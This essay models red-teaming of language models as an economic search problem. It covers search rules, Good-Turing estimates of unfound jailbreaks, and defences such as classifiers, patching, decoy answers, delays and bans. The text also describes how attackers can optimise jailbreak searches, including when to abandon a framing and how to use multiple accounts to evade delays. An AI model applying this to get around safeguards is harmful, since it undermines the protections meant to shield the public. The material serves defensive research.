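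Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined an agent called Pandora who faces a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize. Pandora can stop at any time, and she keeps only the best prize she has found. Weitzman proved that she should give each box a score based on that box alone, open the boxes in order from the highest score down, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than every remaining score. If a box holds a prize worth R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and delay costs nothing, its score is

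z = R − c/p

When all the prizes are equal, the team should open the boxes in order of c/p, the cost per expected find, starting with the lowest. Suppose one line of enquiry takes 10 hours and has a 50% chance of exposing a weakness, while another takes 2 hours and has a 5% chance. These work out to 20 and 40 hours per expected find, so the team should start with the 10-hour line. If it stops at the first success, it will spend 11 hours on average, compared with 11.5 in the other order.

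Red teams do several things that Weitzman listed as missing from his model, including learning about related boxes, backing out of a box halfway and collecting prizes before the search ends. Learning may be the least serious omission, since Adam (1999) showed in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that the same kind of rule remains optimal for many ways of learning during a search. The bigger problem is that Pandora keeps only one prize, while a red team reports every weakness it finds. A team with limited hours can rank lines by pR/c, the expected value found per hour, which gives the same order as before when the prizes are equal.

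### Why severity belongs in the ranking

Some weaknesses matter far more than others. In this example, the value of finding a weakness is the number of hours the team would be willing to spend to find it.

| Line of enquiry | Hours needed | Chance of a find | Value of a find | Hours per expected find | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
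| C | 40 | 10% | 3,000 | 400 | 7.5 |

A team that accounts for severity would put C first, whether it ranks by value per hour or by Weitzman's score, which is 2,600 for C, 80 for A and 60 for B. Ranking by ease alone would put C last.

Red teams face this conflict in practice. At the pace of the UK institute's testers, a team judged by how many jailbreaks it finds could find about 30 for other harms in the time it takes to find one for biological misuse.

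How easy a weakness is to find still matters, because attackers tend to find the easy ones too. Finding a weakness is worth roughly the harm an attacker could do with it, multiplied by the chance that an attacker would discover it before the company fixed it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* applies similar reasoning to software, comparing the cost of running tests and of sorting and fixing bugs with the expected cost of responding to a vulnerability that testing could have prevented. By this reasoning, if a missed weakness would cost 30 times as much, testing is worthwhile until the hourly chance of finding one is 30 times lower.

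Weitzman's model also favors long shots. In his example, a company can develop a process that saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or one that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The long shot costs more, takes longer and is worth less on average, but the company should try it first because a success would end the search. A red team has the same reason to start with long shots if it is looking for the single worst weakness, but not if it keeps going after each success.

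### When to move on

Charnov's model of a gradually emptying patch fits a red team much better than it fits an attacker who needs only one answer. The team wants many distinct weaknesses, and the longer it works on one line of attack, the more often it finds the same ones again. New findings therefore slow down even though the language model hasn't changed. The team should switch to a new line when its rate of new findings falls to the average it could get elsewhere, including the time needed to set up the new line.

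In the berry example, with hours in place of minutes, a team that spent ten hours setting up a line should leave it after searching for 11.5 hours, with about a third of its weaknesses still unfound. Charnov assumed an endless supply of new patches, but a red team has a finite list of lines, so the team can return for the remaining weaknesses once its other lines have slowed to the rate at which it left this one. If the weaknesses differ in severity, the team should measure the value of what it finds per hour instead of the number of weaknesses.

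Some evidence from software security suggests that moving on early from a line of attack helps. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports that teams hunting for vulnerabilities were more effective when they worked breadth first, covering many targets before going deep into any. But the returns from a line of attack may not always diminish. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If that were true of a language model, a red team would have little reason to leave a productive line of attack, and fixing the problems it found would barely reduce the number remaining.

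To apply Charnov's rule, a team has to know its current rate of new findings. The time since the last finding is a poor measure of that rate. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) spent a week testing an image-processing library with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program random inputs in search of failures. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path through the code 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer. Counting findings over a fixed period gives a steadier measure. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

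### How much is left

Böhme borrows a better measure from ecology. He treats testing as a survey of wildlife, in which each input is an animal and each kind of program behavior is a species. The species seen only once then indicate how much the survey has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes, is

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

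where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of findings. If a red team has 200 findings, and 30 kinds of weakness appear only once among them, there is about a 15% chance that the next finding will be of a new kind.

To see why this works, suppose each finding has probability p of showing a particular kind of weakness. The chance that this kind turns up exactly once in n findings is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of f₁/n. The chance that it is missing from the first n findings and turns up in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller. Summed over all kinds, these small differences make the estimate slightly too high on average.

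A single estimate can still be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) calls f₁/n a conservative upper bound on the share of users who will meet an undiscovered bug. In its simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% against a true figure of 27.7%, but it fell below the truth in 47% of samples. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 200 findings means a typical error of at most about seven percentage points. A team that needs a safe limit should add a margin to the estimate.

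The number of kinds seen exactly twice, f₂, gives a rough idea of how many kinds are missing:

kinds still unseen ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If 15 kinds appear twice among the 200 findings, about 30 kinds remain unseen. This is usually an underestimate, because extremely rare kinds barely affect the counts. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a standard method for forecasting how many new kinds further testing will find works well until the sample doubles but can become unstable beyond that.

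Good-Turing estimation can also help a team choose between lines of attack. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies how to find as many dangerous faults in a power grid as possible when several sources each suggest candidates at random. Its rule estimates each source's chance of producing something new, adds a bonus that is larger for sources with fewer draws, and picks the source with the highest total. The paper proves that if sources never overlap, always choosing the one with the highest true chance of something new is optimal.

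That choice can be wrong when testers find the same weaknesses. Suppose one tester always finds weakness A. Two others each find A 40% of the time, a weakness of their own 40% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With two draws, using the reliable tester and then one of the others finds 1.4 distinct weaknesses on average, while using each of the other two once finds 1.44. Testers who find different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than their individual success rates suggest. This is one argument for alliances like Microsoft's with universities and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

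### Where the estimate fails

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. If every rewording counts as a new kind, all 200 findings are unique and the estimate is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found that when text from language models was sorted into fine categories, nearly every item was in its own category and the estimate stayed near 100%. A team should settle its categories before it counts. It should also record duplicates, since a list with one entry per weakness also gives an estimate of 100%.

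Findings often arrive in clusters. A tester who discovers a new framing may log a dozen new, related weaknesses in an hour. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run of a program raises the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The ordinary estimate divides this number by the number of runs, giving 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's alternative counts the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100, or 3%. In tests on real software, someone using the ordinary estimate would waste seven times as much time before stopping as someone using the alternative. A red team could similarly count sessions instead of individual findings.

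A more serious limitation is that the estimate describes the team's own search. A 15% chance that the team's next finding is new is weak evidence of what an attacker who uses different framings would find. Böhme's guarantees likewise cover only inputs that the fuzzer could generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that the estimate measures risk to users only if the reports come from users.

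Adaptive attackers also break the assumption that the chances stay fixed. Fuzzers adapt in a simple way, by building new inputs from earlier ones that found something. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method forecast that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code by the 15-minute mark, but it covered 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators that correct for this kind of learning. An attacker who reads refusals and comes up with new ideas would be much harder to model.

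### When every attempt fails

If a team has found no harmful completions, it has no kinds to count and has to use the rule of three, as FAR.AI did. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failed attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 failed attempts and no successes, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

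That limit isn't very reassuring for a popular service, since a rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million failed attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the team made 100 attempts at each of ten framings, it has learned about only ten framings. Even if 100 attempts would always expose a live framing, failing on all ten is consistent with up to 26% of framings being live. As with repeats and new variations, trying more framings would usually be more informative than making more attempts at each one. The limit also applies only to attackers who choose attempts the way the team did.

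### From a test to millions of users

A model can pass every test and still fail after release, simply because users send so many more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these failures from small tests. They estimate each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance is tiny, and measure how the highest chances grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the chance that only one prompt in n reaches, their method assumes that for large n

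−log Q(n) ≈ A / nᵏ

They estimate A and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it drops by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

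Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they predicted the highest risk among 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer.

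The forecasts were also used to decide whether a red team should spend its budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they are useful mainly for avoiding large mistakes.

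The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send after release. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, far less than the jump from a typical test to billions of requests.

Later work measures the individual chances with fewer samples. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no success. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Outside testers can't do this with a closed model, because it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could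 change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testers may learn little about one wording from testing another.

OpenAI has tried predicting what ordinary users will see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took about 1.3 million real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted and actual rates of misbehavior were strongly correlated (r = 0.91). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change, and its worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

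These simulations can't replace a red team, because few ordinary users attack the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulations become less precise as events become rarer. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for rare, serious risks. A company could use simulation to find common failures and reserve its red team's time for severe ones that the sampled conversations are unlikely to contain.

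### People, programs and prizes

Programs can produce possible weaknesses cheaply, but someone has to check them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate the cost of a validated finding as

cost per finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) / (number of candidates × share confirmed)

Suppose a program produces 1,000 candidates for $1 each, a person paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one, and 5% are real. The total is $51,000 for 50 findings, or $1,020 each. Making the candidates free would save only $20 per finding, while doubling the share that are real would halve the cost per finding. False positives can also be common in searches for jailbreaks. With the Granite judge, a person would have to check about seven flagged answers to find one harmful one.

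The best recent figures are for software bugs. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla later credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, including 180 of high severity. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from finding bugs to checking, ranking and fixing them. For jailbreaks, there seem to be no comparable public figures that include the hours people spend checking results.

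Adding computing power also has diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in the same time may require doubling the machines. At that rate, finding five more bugs would take 32 times as many machines. Programs are therefore well suited to repeating known attacks on every new model. People are probably more useful for inventing framings or, as in FAR.AI's tests, for telling a program where to look.

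Prize schemes pay only for success, so contestants go unpaid for failed attempts. In the earlier of the two Gray Swan contests, the prizes came to about ten cents per attempt and less than $3 per success. But many successes exploit the same weakness, and these figures leave out the cost of running the contest and judging entries. Software companies spend much more on paying for successful attacks. Pesoli and colleagues put Google's payments for vulnerability reports at more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before.

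Prizes also depend on people wanting to take part. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, but the company's chief executive thinks the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep members engaged. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements.

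Paying for every break encourages contestants to collect easy ones, so a sponsor that cares about severe weaknesses should pay more for those. Paying only for the first report of each weakness saves money but discourages duplicate reports, which the sponsor needs for the Good-Turing estimate. A small payment for duplicates could be worth the expense.

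## Which defences make the search more expensive?

A defender can increase the effort a search takes by changing any of the quantities in the one-success model. In the earlier example, 30% of framings were live, attempts within a live framing worked 20% of the time, and a new framing took as much effort as one attempt. A success took as much effort as about 26 attempts. The table shows the effect of various changes, assuming the searcher adapts to each by leaving framings at the best moment.

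| Change | Failures before leaving | Effort per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 26 |
| Success rate within live framings halved to 10% | 5 | 47 |
| Share of live framings halved to 15% | 3 | 53 |
| Effort of switching doubled | 4 | 32 |
| Effort of switching raised tenfold | 8 | 67 |
| Effort of each attempt doubled | 2 | 45 |
| Both halvings and the tenfold rise together | 12 | 198 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the inputs on a real system. They also can't be used to rank the defences. Raising the effort of switching tenfold has the largest effect of any single change, but it is a much larger change than the others. Switching would have to take about 6.6 times as much effort as before to match the effect of halving the share of live framings. The changes also differ in how much work they take to make. A company might make switching much harder with an identity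 check, while halving the share of live framings could take months of research.

Halving the share of live framings slightly more than doubles the effort, because the searcher has to visit twice as many framings and more of them are dead. Halving the success rate has a smaller effect, because it roughly doubles the number of attempts but raises the number of framings the searcher sets up only from seven to about eight.

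Reducing information scent isn't in the table because the baseline searcher already learns from a reply only whether the attempt worked. Hiding any other information keeps the effort from falling below 26.

### Classifiers

A filter lowers a framing's success rate, to zero if it catches the framing every time. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the reply as the model writes it. Both learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written account of what the model may and may not help with. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

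Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. They set out to lower both figures while making the system harder to break.

The first version used a single classifier to judge each reply together with the request, since some replies look harmless in isolation. It took 50% more compute than the older design. The next version added a screening classifier, which checks every exchange and passes about 10% to the main classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the screening stage because the screening classifier never refuses anything itself. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the main classifier, so the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything.

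The final version replaces the lightweight first classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the language model already computes while writing its reply. On one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. These scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps because layers multiply each other's protection only if they tend to miss different attacks.

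| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A high-risk weakness here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last row describes the exercise of more than 1,700 hours mentioned at the start. Participants found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

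The final version uses about 29 times less computing than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of 40 times, but they compare it with the unusually compute-heavy version in the second row.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker because it depends on a single finding. If the final version were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different language models, questions and payments. The results depend on who is searching. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

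False refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. The 0.38% figure comes from the original 2025 system, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that design refused only 0.073% of queries, compared with 0.050% for the final system. The final rate still amounts to 500 refusals per million queries, most of which presumably affect people with harmless purposes.

These classifiers screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers for a subject such as hacking, which Fable 5's safeguards also cover, may block more legitimate requests, because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

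Filters can also make the answers that get past them less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a type that had beaten the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. As described earlier, newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, so a defender shouldn't count on such large drops.

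### Patching known jailbreaks

Developers can also retrain a filter when a new jailbreak appears. *Rapid Response* (2024) did this with a few examples of each attack and automatically generated variations. After retraining, both the known jailbreaks and others unlike the examples succeeded substantially less often, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

It matters a great deal that the protection extends to unseen jailbreaks, because closing a single framing does little to slow a new search. If a model has 100 framings and 30 of them are live, closing one raises the effort only from 26 to about 27. The UK institute expected a similarly limited gain from OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6.

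Even a narrow patch can stop people from copying a jailbreak that someone else found. In the earlier example, a successful search took 26 attempts' worth of effort, and copying a working framing took six. The total effort for 100 people who each want one answer depends on how many can use a jailbreak before the company patches it.

| People who use each jailbreak before the patch | Total effort for 100 people |
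|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 100 | 620 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from patching a jailbreak after its first few uses. Patching it after ten people have used it raises the total by less than a third, compared with never patching it.

Companies can respond this quickly only if they notice the jailbreak, which is easier when people post it publicly. A jailbreak that someone keeps private and rarely uses leaves much less evidence. Patches can also cause false refusals, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did with harmless coding requests.

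### Giving less away

Searchers can learn from the wording of a refusal, from any reasoning the model shows, and from notices about which safeguard intervened. A company can use the same wording for every refusal and hide the model's reasoning. Seeing that reasoning helped the search programs a great deal in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests.

Dutta and colleagues derive a rule for when a question is worth asking purely for information. In simplified form, it is

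expected information > λ × cost of asking

where λ converts cost into bits. Halving what a reply reveals therefore discourages this kind of probing as much as doubling the cost of asking. The rule doesn't cover attempts that might succeed outright, which can be worthwhile even if a failure would teach the searcher nothing.

Unexplained refusals are a problem for honest users. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a stock refusal can't tell whether to add context, ask a colleague or report the refusal as a mistake. If the model's reasoning is also hidden, the nurse has less information for checking the answers it does give.

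A company can avoid some of this harm by naming the general subject that triggered the refusal and offering a way to appeal. Attackers learn relatively little from this, since they already know what they asked about. Fable 5 also notifies users when a weaker model has answered. An attacker can infer from the notice that a classifier intervened, but without it an honest user might mistake the weaker model's answer for Fable's. This trade-off seems reasonable, especially as feedback added only about ten percentage points to attackers' success in the better-controlled tests described earlier.

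### Decoy answers

A defender can also give the searcher false information. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that automated attackers use ordinary refusals to work out which prompts to improve. Their system, ProAct, replaces refusals with decoys that look like successful jailbreaks but contain nothing harmful.

When the model refuses, one program summarizes the topic of the request and another writes a decoy. The second program receives only the summary, so it is less likely to produce a harmful answer by accident. A third program checks whether the decoy is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't.

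In the one-success model, suppose a decoy replaces every refusal and an automated searcher stops at the first apparent success. The search then always ends after one attempt and finds a real harmful answer only 6% of the time, whereas without decoys the searcher would eventually find one.

A searcher who checks every answer can reject decoys and continue, but checking takes effort. If each check takes as much effort as four attempts, a real success takes the equivalent of about 99 attempts instead of 26. Decoys therefore work best against people who can't recognize a false answer, such as malicious novices, and against programs with poor judges.

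Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four automated attackers, six language models and four sets of harmful requests. Attack success fell by an average of between 11 percentage points on GPT-5 mini, which was already hard to break, and 61 points on a small Qwen model. With ProAct, success was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, though 18 of those were already below 5% without it.

The most persistent attacker, which holds whole conversations with its target, still did fairly well against ProAct. Its success rate on GPT-5 mini fell from 37–54%, depending on the set of requests, to 18–32%. ProAct can respond only when something detects the attack, so it worked better with an output filter. On GPT-4.1 mini, the combination kept this attacker's success rate at or below 2% on all four sets.

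The attackers weren't designed to expect decoys, and better judging would presumably reduce the effect. The experiments also involved no human attackers.

The main risk of ProAct is that when the model wrongly refuses an honest user's request, the user gets a fake answer disguised as a real one. Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct doesn't affect usefulness, but they used a standard test of how well a model follows instructions, which isn't designed to provoke refusals. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, 500 queries in every million would get a fake answer. A security engineer might waste a day on one, or a patient might act on it. After an ordinary refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

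### How people respond to decoys

The best evidence on human attackers comes from computer networks, where defenders place fake machines among the real ones. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a trial in which 123 professional red-teamers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. The network had 50 real machines, and about half of the participants also faced 50 decoys. Some participants received a warning that "There may be deception on the network."

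The decoys slowed attackers down. Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. Successful uses of the most popular attack tool fell by 65%. About 52% of the commands aimed at a specific machine went to decoys, roughly what random choice would produce when half the machines are fake. The decoys in this trial therefore seem to have worked mainly by giving attackers more places to look.

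In an earlier case study of a three-person attack team, decoys seemed to attract the attackers. The decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks, because the team went after what looked most vulnerable. When attacks failed, the team tended to blame its own typing or its tools.

Warning people about deception made the decoys more effective. In the larger trial, participants who were warned targeted twice as many decoys as those who weren't, and misidentified 45% more machines. In one phase of the case study, the researchers told the team about decoys that didn't exist. The team spent a long time looking for them and confidently labeled some real machines as fake.

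Once the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide, the team avoided setting off alerts, but it had to use slower methods. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) also found that attackers could spot decoys left with their default features, though that experiment was small and its participants weren't professional testers. Participants in the larger trial had little time to learn how the decoys behaved, and they faced no live defenders and no consequences for being noticed.

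These results suggest that an AI company wouldn't have to keep decoys secret, and might even benefit from announcing them. But a language model's decoys reach anyone whose request it refuses, whereas honest employees rarely have a reason to touch a fake machine on a network. Announcing decoys would also give honest users a reason to doubt real answers. It might be safer to restrict decoys to accounts that have already made many suspicious requests.

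### Delays, bans and identity checks

Companies can also make it harder to keep trying by imposing a delay that grows with each failure. This is attractive because it barely affects someone who fails once or twice. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) uses delays that double with each failure to protect networks of small devices. If the first delay is two seconds, someone who fails twice waits six seconds in total, while a searcher who succeeds on the 19th attempt waits about six days, unless the company caps the delay.

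A searcher with several accounts can avoid most of that wait. With ten accounts, they could make two attempts on each, with a delay of only two seconds per account. Growing delays therefore need a way to limit the number of accounts, such as identity checks. These checks require honest users to give up some privacy and exclude people without the right documents. They can also be hard to carry out. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

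Singh and colleagues also make each device solve a small computing puzzle before the network answers it. In their tests, puzzles at difficulty 14 deterred an attacker with $50. Stopping an organized group with $10,000 took difficulty 22 and some detection. Each step in difficulty doubles the work, so a puzzle at difficulty 22 takes 256 times as much computing as one at difficulty 14. Trusted users get easier puzzles or none. An AI company could also relax its limits for people it has vetted, as Anthropic does when it gives cyberdefenders access to Mythos 5.

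Automation makes delays much less of a burden. Singh and colleagues give an example with 10,000 requests, 30% more for decoys, and an eight-second delay per request. These inputs give about 29 hours of waiting, worth about $1,440 at $50 an hour, and 32 cents of computing. The paper reports $144 and $3.20, which don't match the inputs. Almost all of the cost is the attacker's time. A program can wait unattended, so the delays would cost an automated attacker far less, unless the answer was urgent.

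Repeated attempts also make searchers easier to tell from honest users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, which is the most that Anthropic's classifier does. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 39% chance of at least one flag, so banning people after a single flag would be unfair. The same person has only about a one in 6,000 chance of five or more flags. If the classifier has a 50% chance of flagging each of a searcher's attempts, a searcher who makes 19 attempts has about a 99% chance of at least five flags.

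These calculations assume that flags are independent, but a biologist or security researcher may trigger the same false alarm every day. A company should therefore review such accounts before banning them. It also has to connect a user's attempts across conversations, and across accounts if the user has several. This requires keeping records of what people ask, which is another disadvantage for honest users.

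Account bans increase the effort each attempt takes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of triggering a ban, and replacing the account takes as much effort as 40 attempts. On average, bans add four attempts' worth of effort to each attempt, and the effort per success rises from 26 to about 99. The searcher does best to leave each framing after two failures instead of three, because attempts now take more effort relative to new framings.

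Making new framings harder to set up, by contrast, makes the searcher more persistent. When switching takes ten times the effort, the searcher gives up on only about 17% of the live framings they try, compared with 51% before. Each success still takes far more effort, even though the searcher abandons fewer live framings. The searcher also sends about 27 prompts instead of 19, which gives monitoring more prompts to examine.

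None of these measures affects someone who can do the task with an open-weight model on their own computer or with a model from a company with weaker safeguards.

### When an attack stops being worthwhile

Extra effort deters an attacker only if it makes the attack cost more than it is worth. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model this choice by adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The attacker gains G from a success and pays c per attempt. If each attempt works with probability q, the expected profit from y attempts is

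G × [1 − (1 − q)ʸ] − c × y

The expression in square brackets is the effort curve for a single request. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives the most profitable number of attempts:

y = log(L × G/c) / L, where L = −log(1 − q)

If q is at or below 1 − exp(−c/G), the attacker does best to make no attempts. When a success is worth many attempts, this threshold is very close to c/G. The table shows the case where a success is worth 100 attempts.

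| Chance of success per attempt | Most profitable number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 96% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 2.7% | 37 | 63% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| 1.5% | 27 | 34% |
| 1% | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |

As the defence improves, the attacker first makes more attempts to compensate, then quickly gives up. An increase in attempts per attacker in a company's logs may therefore be a sign that its safeguards are working.

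In this model, the attacker makes all y attempts even if an early one succeeds. Someone iterating prompts can stop at the first success. If they know that q is constant, they should keep trying as long as q is above c/G, however many attempts have failed. If q is 2%, they would need 50 attempts on average and would eventually succeed. A defense that lowers q to just above c/G only delays this attacker, but lowering it slightly further, to below c/G, prevents the attack.

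The one-success model has a similar threshold. Someone who thinks an answer is worth 40 attempts should start a search that takes 26, but not one that takes 47. Someone who thinks it is worth 1,000 attempts would carry on even if the defender made all three changes in the last row of the first table, because those raise the effort to only 198 attempts. Curious users may not follow this logic, since many of them enjoy the search.

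Ebel and Mitra also work out how much a defender should spend, given that the attacker will respond. The best amount can jump when the system's initial weakness changes slightly. It is also generally well above the best amount under an earlier model, which did not include attackers' reactions and in which the best amount never exceeded about 37% of the expected loss.

The threshold c/G falls when attempts take fewer resources or success becomes more valuable, and progress in AI can cause both. If a new model's harmful answers are worth ten times as much to an attacker, the chance of success per attempt has to be about a tenth as high to deter them. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore not be enough for the next.

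In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a related reason for the company's pause on releasing new frontier models. He said its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A pause keeps the public from attacking the new models, but it also keeps honest users from benefiting from them.
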